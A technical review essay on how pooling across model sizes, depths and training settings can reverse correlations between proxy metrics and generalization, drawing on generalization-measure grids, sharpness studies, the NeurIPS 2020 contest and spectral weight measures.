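**Ranking unlabelled models.** The pooled correlation is the relevant one when a team wants to test the most promising models first but doesn't know their sizes. Novick called it "ridiculous" that a doctor should give a drug to patients of unknown gender but withhold it from both men and women. The pattern is ridiculous as advice on treatment, but it makes sense as a prediction. Pearl notes that a treated patient of unknown gender in his example is probably male and so more likely to recover. Similarly, a high proxy score in the table predicts a better result on the target if the run's size is unknown, but a worse one if the size is known.

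The further assumption is that the new models come from the same mixture, with the same shares of each size and the same link between size and proxy. If high-proxy models in the new batch were no more likely to be large than low-proxy ones, the high-proxy models would succeed 40% of the time and the low-proxy models 50%, so the ranking would be backwards. The assumption is often unnecessary, because a model's parameter count is easy to read from its files. A team that knows the sizes should rank large models above small ones and, within each size, models with low proxy scores above those with high scores.

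To choose a setting at a fixed size, the team needs the correlation among runs of that size. The proxy need not influence the target, since the team changes the learning rate and only uses the proxy to predict the result. But the new candidates must differ from one another in the same way as the runs in the sweep, because a proxy that ranks learning rates correctly may fail to rank datasets. König and colleagues cite work in which the choice of the best training data flipped when other training settings changed.

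If there are few runs at the chosen size, the team may prefer an average over all sizes, which is more precise but assumes that the relation is similar at each size. König and colleagues describe the same trade-off in studies that pool model families. The larger sample gives an average effect, which may not apply to the training recipe of interest.

**Predicting what a larger model will do.** The right quantity here is the correlation, defined in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), between a small model's score on the proxy metric and a large model's score on the target metric. Neither the pooled nor the within-stratum correlation measures this. Each data point pairs two models, for example with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the points differ in the training dataset or in how much of it the models see. A proxy could rank all the runs correctly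 at each size and still predict the larger model's results poorly if the best recipe changes with size. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as models grow.

If a team instead wants to know how well the large model will perform in absolute terms, the trend from one size to the next matters. König and colleagues cite an accurate forecast of this kind, in which developers predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Both versions assume that the relation extends to the larger scale, and small models alone cannot confirm this. If an ability appears only above a certain size, smaller models will not show it.

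**Improving the target by changing the proxy** works only if the proxy has a causal effect on the target. A correlation can estimate that effect only if the stratifying variables satisfy the back-door criterion and the strata contain overlapping proxy scores. In the first nine-run example, no 4-layer network scored above 3, so the sweep can't show how a score of 8 would affect the target at that depth.

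The effect of changing a proxy also depends on how one changes it. Suppose the proxy is the total size of a network's weights. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, one can divide a layer's weights and biases by ten and multiply the next layer's weights by ten. This can change the proxy greatly, but it changes no predictions and therefore leaves accuracy the same. Penalizing large weights during training also changes the proxy, but it affects what the network learns. A correlation across runs does not distinguish between the two methods.

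### Controlling for everything

Omitting a confounder can reverse a correlation, but holding every available variable fixed is not a safe remedy. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* proves that the conclusion can reverse each time an analyst adds another factor, however many there are. In its worked example, the first of two treatments has the higher overall success rate, 80% against 60%. Splitting the cases by one factor gives it the lower rate in both subgroups, at 20% against 35% and 89% against 94%. Also splitting by a second factor gives it the higher rate in all four subgroups, and adding a third gives it the lower rate in all eight.

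The proof is geometric. Each treatment is drawn as an arrow on a plane, with failures on the horizontal axis and successes on the vertical axis, so a steeper arrow means a higher success rate. We can split both arrows in two so that the treatment with the steeper overall arrow has the shallower arrow in each subgroup. Splitting the arrows within every subgroup in the same way reverses the order again. For three factors, this takes seven splits.

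This shows that repeated reversals are possible, but not that they are common. They also require the treatments to be distributed very unevenly across subgroups. In the worked example, the first subgroup contains 13% of cases under one treatment and 58% under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the corresponding theorem that a factor unrelated to the treatment cannot reverse the treatment's association with the outcome. In a full grid, each learning rate occurs equally often at every depth, so splitting by depth cannot reverse the average effect of learning rate on accuracy. Splitting by depth can still reverse the proxy's correlation with its target, because researchers measure the proxy rather than set it, so its values may vary with depth.

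Pearl presents a diagram with five factors in which the estimate alternates between biased and unbiased as one controls for them in order. Controlling for the first factor blocks a confounding path. Adding the second, a collider, opens another path and introduces bias, and adding the third removes that bias. Controlling for more factors can therefore make an estimate worse, and the estimate after the last reversal is not necessarily the correct one.

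Following the advice literally also defeats its purpose in a sweep. If a team varies depth, learning rate and batch size, then compares only runs that match on all three, those runs differ only in their random seed. The correlation between proxy and target across them can't help the team choose a learning rate. Smaller strata also make chance patterns more likely. Even if proxy and target are unrelated, the correlations in three strata will all have the same sign one time in four, and they can be large when each stratum has few runs.

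The team should hold fixed the axes it cannot change and vary the one it wants to choose. When researchers set the axes on a grid or at random before training, neither the proxy nor the target can affect them, so holding them fixed will not create the bias that comes from selecting runs by whether they were released or by their final loss.

### A within-stratum correlation without an effect

Even a strong correlation within carefully defined strata does not prove that changing the proxy would change the target. For example, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) studies six architectures for world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change in response to agents' actions. Five of the six receive a graph, estimated from data, of which variables influence which. The proxy is the error in this graph, and the target is the world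 model's prediction error in unfamiliar situations. If accurate graphs help, the two errors should rise together.

Across all 1,240 runs, graph accuracy correlates negatively with model performance. Among runs with the same environment, observation type, intervention level and architecture, the correlation is positive and reaches 0.59 in the hardest evaluation. The study identifies this reversal as Simpson's paradox, since pooling mixes environments that differ about tenfold in both number of variables and scale of errors. The positive correlation could easily be read as evidence that more accurate graphs improve models.

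But the sixth architecture never receives a graph, and its prediction error still has a correlation of 0.69 with graph error in the same evaluation. Graph errors cannot affect a model that does not use the graph, so something else must link the two errors. The study attributes the link to intervention strength, the probability that agents in the training data act at random instead of optimally. More random action exposes more of the environment's behaviour, which improves both the graph and the world model. Intervention strength has a correlation of −0.75 with graph error and −0.48 with prediction error, and holding it fixed reduces the correlation between the two errors to −0.01.

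The common-cause explanation may be incomplete for two reasons. The study lists intervention level among the variables that define its strata, so the 0.59 would already be calculated with that level held fixed. Also, in a simple linear model, a common cause with those two correlations would produce a correlation of only 0.36. The result for the sixth architecture does not depend on this explanation.

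Comparing models with and without a graph comes closer to an experiment. Across the main evaluation, three of the architectures that use a graph were not significantly better than the model without one, and a fourth was worse. A graph did help in one altered environment, a stretched room that agents could only partly observe. There, the study's main architecture had about half the error of the graph-free model. But the graph was identical in all five altered versions of that room, so its accuracy cannot explain why it helped in some and not in others.

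## Controlled sweeps of generalization measures

A network's generalization gap is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on test data. Theorists have proposed dozens of measures, most of them calculated from the trained weights, that should be larger in networks with larger gaps. Many come from mathematical upper bounds on the gap, but these bounds are usually too loose to be informative for real networks. Researchers therefore test the measures as proxies by training networks across a planned grid of settings and checking whether a measure ranks them in the same order as the gap does.

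### A grid of 2,187 networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained convolutional networks to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They varied seven settings: batch size (examples per update), dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and width. Each setting had three values, so the full grid contained 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Including repeats and another grid on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

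Training stopped when the loss on the training data reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. Even with this rule, the small remaining differences in loss had a Kendall's tau of 0.15 with the gap. Stopping at a common loss is safer than selecting finished models that happen to have equal loss, because that selection can create a spurious correlation. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach the threshold and were discarded, so the grid stayed almost complete.

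The grid left out data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the images. Networks trained this way often could not reach the threshold. They also tend to generalize better, so a measure that only tracked whether augmentation was used would have looked like a good predictor.

The table shows Kendall's tau between the gap and nine of the 40 or so measures on CIFAR-10. Each axis column uses pairs of networks that differ only in that setting, the pooled column uses all pairs, and Ψ is the mean of the seven axis columns. A positive value means the measure behaves as theory predicts.

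| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimizer | Weight decay | Width | Pooled | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral norms, product | −0.46 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.91 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Spectral norms, "sum" | −0.46 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0.91 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
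| Frobenius norms, product | 0.44 | −0.20 | 0.54 | −0.91 | 0.32 | 0.73 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| Frobenius norms, "sum" | 0.44 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.73 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.32 | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.21 | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Fisher-Rao metric | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.55 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
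| Sharpness | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. The Fisher-Rao metric is a lower bound on the path norm. Sharpness is high if a change to the weights that is small relative to their size raises the training error to 10%.

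The two rows for spectral norms differ only in the depth column and the two summary columns. For a network of depth d, the "sum" is d times the d-th root of the product of the squared norms, so it ranks networks of equal depth exactly as the product does. Adding layers raises the product but lowers the "sum", and deeper networks in this grid had smaller generalization gaps. This difference in how the measures change with depth moves the pooled coefficient from −0.56 for the product to +0.10 for the "sum".

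The "sum" of spectral norms very probably shows an aggregation reversal, since its coefficients on the six axes other than depth are all negative. We can estimate its tau at a fixed depth by averaging its pooled coefficient with that of the product, which gives −0.23. If the two measures rank networks of different depths in exactly opposite orders, those pairs cancel and only pairs of equal depth contribute to the average. These are a third of all pairs, so tau among them would be about −0.7. On SVHN, the corresponding measure had a pooled coefficient of 0.46, and its coefficients on the other six axes were again all negative.

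The pooled correlation between a measure and the generalization gap can change sign between datasets even when the sign on each axis stays the same. For distance from the initial weights, the coefficient is positive for depth and negative for the other six axes on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The pooled coefficient is −0.26 on CIFAR-10 but +0.18 on SVHN, where depth has more influence on the gap. Ranking networks from shallowest to deepest gives a pooled tau with the gap of 0.62 on SVHN and 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

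Several norm measures have correlations with the gap that differ in sign across axes. The product of Frobenius norms rises with the gap on four axes and falls on three, so neither its pooled coefficient of −0.30 nor its Ψ of 0.12 describes the relationship well. Dropout is one of the negative axes. More dropout usually narrows the gap, but in this grid it also seems to have increased the norms, which one would not expect from norm-based bounds.

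### The granulated Kendall coefficient

Jiang and colleagues introduced Ψ, the granulated Kendall coefficient, because a measure can have a high pooled tau just by tracking one influential setting. To calculate it for axis i, one first divides the runs into groups that agree on every setting except i. If there are mᵢ such groups and n axes, then

ψᵢ = (1/mᵢ) × (sum of Kendall's tau over the groups)

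Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ)/n

Take the first nine-run sweep, with three depths and three learning rates, in which the pooled tau between proxy and accuracy was 0.50. For the learning-rate axis there are three groups, one per depth:

| Group | Proxy | Accuracy | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1, 2, 3 | 72%, 71%, 70% | −1 |
| 8 layers | 4, 5, 6 | 76%, 75%, 74% | −1 |
| 16 layers | 7, 8, 9 | 80%, 79%, 78% | −1 |

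The mean is −1, so ψ for learning rate is −1. For the depth axis, the runs in each of the three groups share a learning rate. The first group has proxy scores 1, 4 and 7 with accuracies 72%, 76% and 80%. Tau is +1 in all three groups, so ψ for depth is +1. The average of the two ψ values is Ψ = 0.

The two ψ values describe the proxy exactly, but averaging them loses that information, because a random proxy would also have a Ψ near zero. Ψ gives each axis the same weight, so it depends on which settings the researchers chose to vary. Adding two axes on which the proxy ranked runs in the wrong order would bring Ψ to −0.5, even though the results for depth and learning rate would be unchanged.

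For the real grid, Jiang and colleagues consider a measure that captures depth perfectly and guesses at random among networks of equal depth. It would have a pooled tau of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. Ψ corrects for the pooling effect by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting. Each of the seven axes has 729 groups of three networks, which gives 15,309 pairs in total, or about 0.6% of the 2.4 million available. Ψ is therefore a poor guide to how well a measure ranks networks that differ in several settings.

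### Conditional mutual information

A second score in the same study comes from work on inferring causal diagrams from data. The algorithm behind it starts with a line between every two variables and deletes a line if the two become independent once some set of other variables is known. The score applies this test to a measure and the gap:

1. Take a pair of networks and note which has the higher measure and which has the larger gap.
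2. Choose at most two axes, such as depth and learning rate, and sort the pairs by the values that both networks have on those axes. One cell might hold all pairs in which the first network has two blocks of layers and the second has eight.
3. Within each cell, find the probabilities p(a, b) of the four possible combinations of answers. Their mutual information is the sum of p(a, b) log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))], which is zero if the two answers are independent.
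4. Average over the cells, then divide by the average uncertainty (entropy) about which gap is larger. The result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for all 29 choices of no axis, one axis or two axes, and keep the lowest result.

Parameter count scores zero because depth and width determine it. Sharpness scores 0.054, compared with 0.050 for the true gap with random noise added (a standard deviation of five percentage points). Conditioning on depth alone reduces the information one spectral measure provides about the gap from about 0.22 to 0.08, so much of the measure's apparent predictive power came from depth.

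The score ignores the direction of a relation. A spectral measure with a Ψ of −0.51 scores 0.056, slightly more than sharpness with its Ψ of +0.52. A team using the score to pick a proxy would have to find the sign separately, and the sign is what pooling can reverse. (A 2020 contest on predicting generalization later used a version of this score.)

It also conditions on too few settings to support a causal conclusion. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that if more than two settings influence both the measure and the gap, fixing only two leaves confounding paths open. Fixing all seven would not help, because each cell would then compare two particular settings. With no variation left to analyse, every measure would score zero.

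### Scoring by the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues object more generally to averaging. They argue that a theory of generalization should predict what happens when a network's depth changes, and that success on learning rate doesn't make up for failure on depth. They trained networks with all 1,000 combinations of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets, using ten random seeds for each, and compared 24 measures.

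Their unit of analysis is an environment, a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, such as depth 2 against depth 3 with everything else equal. Ten seeds on each side give 100 pairs of networks. If G is the gap and C the measure, the sign error in an environment is

SE = ½ × average of [1 − sign(G′ − G) × sign(C′ − C)]

where the prime marks the second network of a pair. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. A coin flip would score 0.5. The robust sign error is the largest value over all environments. In the nine-run sweep, the sign error is 0 for every change of depth and 1 for every change of learning rate. The average is 0.5, but the worst case is 1, and it points to the axis on which the proxy fails.

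Differences in the gap can also be noise from a finite test set. The study therefore weights each pair of runs by how reliably the test data show which run has the larger gap. With 10,000 test images, this weighting removes pairs whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points. The study also drops environments with too few usable pairs. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments that vary width remain, because width hardly affected the gap. A low coefficient for width in an unfiltered analysis may therefore be weak evidence about the measure.

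Every one of the 24 measures had a robust sign error of 1. For each, in other words, there was at least one change of setting for which it predicted the wrong direction on every usable pair. This is a severe standard, since one failure among thousands of environments counts as much as failure in all of them. The 90th percentile and the results for each axis, which the study also reports, are more informative:

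- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would narrow the gap. Some based on Frobenius norms grew with more data in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Most measures failed in many environments. A few based on PAC-Bayes theory, which considers how well a network tolerates random changes to its weights, did better. On SVHN alone, the path norm was right in every depth environment.
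- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the rest.

Individual environments can show where a measure fails. One PAC-Bayes measure had ten environments on SVHN in which it mispredicted the effect of depth more than 1% of the time. All ten involved very wide networks trained at low learning rates on the smallest dataset, which had 6,250 images. When Dziugaite and colleagues merged environments that shared the same change, such as from depth 2 to depth 3, regardless of the other settings, the worst-case error of some measures fell well below 1 because averaging hid their failures.

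Many of the measures still predicted the size of the gap better than a constant prediction did. The study tested this separately by fitting a straight line from each measure to the size of the gap, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error over the 1,000 combinations. Predicting the rough size of a gap is easier than predicting the direction of every change.

Some results also differ between the two grids. For changes of depth on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found several measures that worked well on average, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than chance. Most networks in the earlier grid used dropout, while none in the later one did, and the ranges of the settings differed. Both studies found that path norm and PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well on average and that spectral measures did badly.

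### Sharpness across training recipes

Sharpness measures were the most successful family in the 2019 grid, but that grid excluded data augmentation. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) included it in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They trained 200 ResNets (a common convolutional design) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, augmentation, mixup (training on blends of two images) and the strength of a method that steers training toward flat solutions. They kept only models with at most 1% training error.

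They used adaptive sharpness, the rise in training loss from perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. Rescaling one layer and compensating in the next doesn't change adaptive sharpness, so such rescaling can't explain a failure of this proxy.

Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup, sharper models had clearly higher test error. Over all ResNets, Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the calculation normalized the networks' outputs. The negative value is an aggregation reversal. A team that has settled on its augmentation could reasonably use sharpness to compare ResNets trained at different learning rates, but not to decide whether to add augmentation. For vision transformers, the relation was weak even within the groups, and without normalization it was clearly negative, at −0.68.

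Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. Higher learning rates led to flatter solutions, especially among models with the same augmentation and mixup. A high learning rate often improves generalization when training a ResNet from scratch, so flat models do well. But in fine-tuning, a high learning rate can destroy useful features the model has already learned. Among 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, flatter models had higher error on altered or unusual images. The sign of the correlation between flatness and generalization thus depended on whether a high learning rate helped.

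Batch size and weight decay can affect training in much the same way as learning rate, by changing the amount of random noise in the updates. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that studies of sharpness commonly vary all three, though they reflect "essentially the same underlying trend". These three of the seven axes in the 2019 grid may therefore amount to one test repeated three times. This affects how to read Ψ for sharpness, which has three of its four highest coefficients on those axes.

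One experiment held every setting fixed. It used 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed. On one set of difficult sentences their error ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04 on any of the tests. No setting could act as a common cause here, and almost no positive association remained. (The same result could arise if sharpness barely varied between seeds.)

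### Later grids

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these tests to new targets and kinds of network. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the granulated and sign-error analyses with three convolutional designs. Their target was the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered CIFAR-10 images. In the design that resembles the one from 2019, many measures performed near or below chance when the learning rate changed, but considerably better when weight decay changed. A measure's good average was again a poor guide to how it performed when a particular hyperparameter changed.

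Network design also mattered. Calibration measures, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, had an average Ψ of 0.355 in one design but only 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two. Pooling all three could have made calibration look moderately useful in every design.

Nakai and colleagues then tested how well each measure works for choosing a network. They score each choice from 0, for the network with the smallest gap, to 1, for the one with the largest. The best sharpness measure averaged 0.132, against 0.178 for accuracy on unaltered validation images and 0.394 for a random choice. The intervals for the first two overlap, so the advantage of sharpness over ordinary validation is uncertain. A network can also have a small gap because it does badly on both kinds of data, so a small gap does not guarantee high accuracy.

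Two other 2026 studies found that correlations changed sign with the kind of training or network. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, over grids of learning rate and batch size, also varying weight decay for the AdamW optimizer. Under AdamW, classical sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tested an estimate based on a statistical formula for how far training loss understates test loss. The estimate's Kendall's tau with the gap was −0.31, −0.44 and −0.14 in three types of network and +0.24 in a fourth.

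The evidence for new measures is still often a single correlation coefficient calculated over many settings. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) defines a family of sharpness measures with an adjustable parameter and reports the version with the highest Kendall correlation for each task. Choosing the version on the same runs used to test it makes the result look better than it would on new runs, and a coefficient over the whole range of settings doesn't show whether the measure tracks generalization along each axis. *Flatness After All?* (2025) instead calculates Kendall's tau in a moving window that covers half the data points. This can reveal a relation that weakens or reverses over part of the range, but a window that wide may still mix several settings.

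Scoring proxies separately in each sweep is a simple way to avoid mixing. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, did this for vision models that learn from unlabelled images by matching different crops of the same picture. One proxy was classification accuracy. Another was correspondence, the ability to match the same part of an object across two images. The targets were four tasks that need spatial detail: estimating depth, estimating pose, tracking points and segmenting scenes. The study correlated each proxy with each target in three sets of runs, and correspondence was the better predictor in all three:

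- one set removed or replaced components of the training method;
- one drew crop sizes at random from a range and varied its lower limit;
- one used a single fixed crop size per run and varied that size.

The sweep of fixed crop sizes shows how a proxy can fail when only one setting varies. The proxy, nearest-neighbour classification (giving an image the label of the most similar training images), was most accurate when crops covered 40% of the picture, while the four target tasks did best at 60% or more. Between these sizes, classification got worse as the targets generally improved. A team that chose crop size by classification accuracy would have picked crops too small for the target tasks.

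The random-size sweep gave noisier results, which Sunagad and colleagues attribute to two simultaneous changes. Raising the lower limit makes the average crop larger and also makes crop sizes less varied. Varying a single setting can therefore introduce a confounder, and the fixed-size sweep was needed to separate the two effects. In a third set of runs, which removed components, dropping the small additional crops reduced nearest-neighbour accuracy from 79.1% to 72.4%, but semantic correspondence only from 32.0% to 31.2%. Other changes ruined both. If the three sets were pooled, a few ruined models could dominate the correlation and make classification look like a better guide to crop size than it is.

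### What a planned grid controls

Because a full grid balances the settings, comparing averages shows how each setting affects both the measure and the generalization gap. But researchers assign only the settings. They cannot choose the final value of a measure such as path norm while leaving everything else unchanged, because the norm results from the settings, the data and the random seed.

Even the granulated coefficient can't show whether sharpness affects the gap. In a group of networks that differ only in learning rate, the learning rate may influence both sharpness and the gap. A ψ near 1 means that it moves both in the same direction, which could happen even if sharpness had no effect on the gap. Fixing the other six settings removes them as confounders, but the learning rate is still a possible common cause, and it is the main reason the networks in the group differ. This matters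 a great deal for explaining why networks generalize, though it may not matter for choosing a learning rate.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the difference with support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. One bound on their error grows with the length of the learned weight vector. Doubling that vector raises the bound but changes no predictions, much like rescaling the layers of a ReLU network. The length can be a useful proxy when the usual training rule produces it, but not when someone changes it afterwards.

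Researchers can then add the measure to the training objective and check whether lowering it narrows the gap. Methods that seek flat solutions do this for sharpness, and their success is one reason researchers still take sharpness seriously. Jiang and colleagues explain why a negative result would be hard to interpret. The added term may make training harder, so that the network never reaches a low value of the measure. The optimizer may also already keep the measure low, in which case an explicit penalty would add little even if the measure did control the gap.

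## The 2020 generalization contest and its reanalysis

Testing a generalization measure on a full grid takes more computing power than most researchers have, so the organizers of a 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, trained the networks themselves and asked entrants only for a measure. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) set out the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. An entry was a program that received a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The program ran on the organizers' server without internet access, so entrants never saw the networks that decided the ranking.

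For development, entrants could download two sets of image classifiers:

- **Task 1** had 96 networks in the style of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ("dense") ones, trained on CIFAR-10. They covered every combination of one or three convolutional blocks, one or two dense layers, two widths, two dropout rates, two weight decays and three batch sizes.
- **Task 2** had 54 networks of a design called Network in Network, trained on the house numbers of SVHN. They covered three depths, three dropout rates, two weight decays and three batch sizes.

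Entrants received a description of each network's architecture and a file of its weights. They could see the network's depth and width, but the organizers had removed the dropout layers and any record of the optimizer. The organizers chose the winners using four further tasks, including some with photographs of flowers, pets and clothing.

The ranking used the conditional mutual information score from the 2019 grid, averaged over tasks. This score ignores direction, so a measure that rises with the generalization gap across all networks but falls as the gap rises at every depth can score as well as one that rises with the gap in both cases. Jiang and colleagues also defined a version of the granulated Kendall coefficient, but only as a check that takes less computation.

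The contest score could differ widely from ordinary correlations. In a September 2020 thread on the contest forum, *explain the baseline behavior*, the user charlesmartin14 (2020) reported that the organizers' sharpness measure had a Kendall's tau between 0.49 and 0.82 in each of six groups of Task 1 networks, yet scored only 0.0055 on that task. Training accuracy scored higher, at 0.081, although its tau in the same groups ranged from −0.60 to 0.01. The score is the lowest value across several choices of which settings to hold fixed. Sharpness was informative among networks of similar architecture, so its low score probably comes from a comparison that mixed architectures.

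The reply came from ydjiang, whom CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) lists as the contest's organizer. He called the score extremely harsh but defended it by citing an example from the 2019 study, in which a measure that tracks only depth still has a pooled tau well above zero.

### Scale and shape

In 2021 Charles Martin (presumably the forum user) and Michael Mahoney published a reanalysis of the two public tasks, using measures that need only the weights. For a layer with weight matrix W, they computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches inputs along its main directions. A histogram of these eigenvalues is the layer's spectrum.

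The scale measure, LogSpectralNorm, averages log₁₀ λ_max over layers, where λ_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue, which is the square of its spectral norm. Martin and Mahoney use an average because a sum would depend trivially on depth, as the product of spectral norms did in the 2019 grid.

The shape measure, Alpha, describes how quickly the spectrum thins out toward large eigenvalues. In many trained layers the upper part of the histogram roughly follows a power law,

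density(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

between some cutoff and λ_max. If α is 2, doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 4; if α is 4, it divides the density by 16. A small α means a heavy tail, with relatively many large eigenvalues. Alpha is the average of the fitted exponents over all layers. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant shifts λ_max but leaves α as it was.

In theory, each measure should correlate with test accuracy in a particular direction. Norm-based bounds suggest that networks with smaller norms generalize better. Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization holds that training builds correlations into the weights, which appear as heavy tails. On this theory, a smaller Alpha should go with higher test accuracy.

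### Two reversals in Task 2

Martin and Mahoney grouped the networks by model number, so that all networks in a group had the same depth. In their plots, test accuracy rises with the scale measure and falls with Alpha within every group. Pooling the groups reverses both trends in Task 2 but neither in Task 1. The heavy-tailed theory predicts the trends within the groups, while the norm-based bounds predict the reversed trends in the pooled Task 2 data.

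The table gives the results by group. Each cell shows R² (the squared Pearson correlation with test accuracy), then Kendall's tau. The last column is for AlphaHat, which combines the measures in the other two columns.

| Group | Layers | LogSpectralNorm | Alpha | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, 0xx | 4 | 0.34; 0.41 | 0.55; −0.55 | 0.00; −0.06 |
| Task 1, 1xx | 5 | 0.68; 0.73 | 0.88; −0.48 | 0.01; 0.00 |
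| Task 1, 2xx | 5 | 0.59; 0.73 | 0.69; −0.52 | 0.49; 0.70 |
| Task 1, 5xx | 8 | 0.58; 0.60 | 0.09; −0.10 | 0.01; 0.10 |
| Task 1, 6xx | 8 | 0.22; 0.59 | 0.67; −0.32 | 0.00; −0.04 |
| Task 1, 7xx | 9 | 0.58; 0.61 | 0.45; −0.51 | 0.04; −0.06 |
| Task 2, 6xx | 7 | 0.21; 0.36 | 0.36; −0.25 | 0.12; −0.14 |
| Task 2, 9xx | 10 | 0.17; 0.47 | 0.64; −0.87 | 0.59; −0.87 |
| Task 2, 10xx | 10 | 0.32; 0.60 | 0.62; −0.67 | 0.41; −0.38 |
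| Task 2, 2xx | 13 | 0.05; 0.01 | 0.69; −0.74 | 0.77; −0.75 |

Averaged over groups, the scale measure has an R² of 0.50 and a tau of 0.61 in Task 1, and an R² of 0.19 and a tau of 0.36 in Task 2. Alpha has an R² of 0.55 and a tau of −0.41 in Task 1, and an R² of 0.58 and a tau of −0.63 in Task 2. These tables have no pooled coefficients, so the evidence for the reversal is the trend lines in the scatter plots. That evidence is stronger for Alpha than for the scale measure. Alpha's weakest Task 2 group is the 7-layer group, while the scale measure has almost no rank correlation with accuracy at 13 layers.

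The groups are small. Group 9xx has only six networks, covering one batch size, three dropout rates and two weight decays. With six networks, two unrelated measurements would have a tau of 0.47 or more, positive or negative, about 27% of the time. The settings that Martin and Mahoney list for each group also don't match the contest's grids. They imply 84 networks in Task 1 and 60 in Task 2, but the grids contain 96 and 54. Groups 9xx and 10xx both have 10 layers, so the Task 2 reversal involves only three depths.

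Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale measures capture coarse differences between architectures, such as depth, and that shape measures capture finer differences from batch size, dropout or weight decay. Their tentative explanation, which they did not test, is that practitioners already control norms during training, directly or indirectly, particularly when they change coarse settings such as depth, while nobody trains for a small Alpha.

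Their own results complicate the distinction. The average log of the Frobenius norm is also a scale measure, but within the Task 2 groups it falls as accuracy rises, much as Alpha does, with an average tau of −0.57. The error of the power-law fit predicts accuracy in Task 2 slightly better than Alpha, the fitted exponent, with an average R² of 0.71 against 0.58. A power law fits many of the contest's spectra badly, and Alpha may partly reflect the quality of the fit. Scale measures can also be informative within a group. In five of the six Task 1 groups, LogSpectralNorm ranks the networks more consistently than Alpha, but in the opposite direction from what the bounds suggest.

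Martin and Mahoney had a stake in the outcome because they had developed the shape measures. Martin's company, Calculation Consulting, holds the copyright in WeightWatcher, the free software that computes them. Martin and Mahoney also went looking for a Simpson's paradox and interpreted it after finding it. But the contest's design set the depths, so they could not have chosen the strata to fit the results.

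### AlphaHat

AlphaHat multiplies shape by scale in each layer and averages the products over the L layers:

AlphaHat = (1/L) × (sum over layers of α × log₁₀ λ_max)

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) had already used AlphaHat to compare published models. With AlphaHat, the Task 2 reversal disappears from the contest data, and accuracy falls as AlphaHat rises both within each group and when the groups are pooled. Martin and Mahoney think this consistency probably explains the measure's earlier success.

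However, the absence of a reversal is only weak evidence that AlphaHat is a good measure, because a measure that returned random numbers wouldn't show one either. In five of the six Task 1 groups, AlphaHat's tau lies between −0.06 and 0.10. In the sixth it is 0.70, which has the wrong sign. The values near zero probably occur because Alpha falls and log λ_max rises as accuracy improves, so their product hardly changes. Combining the two measures solved the problem in Task 2 but lost most of the within-group information in Task 1.

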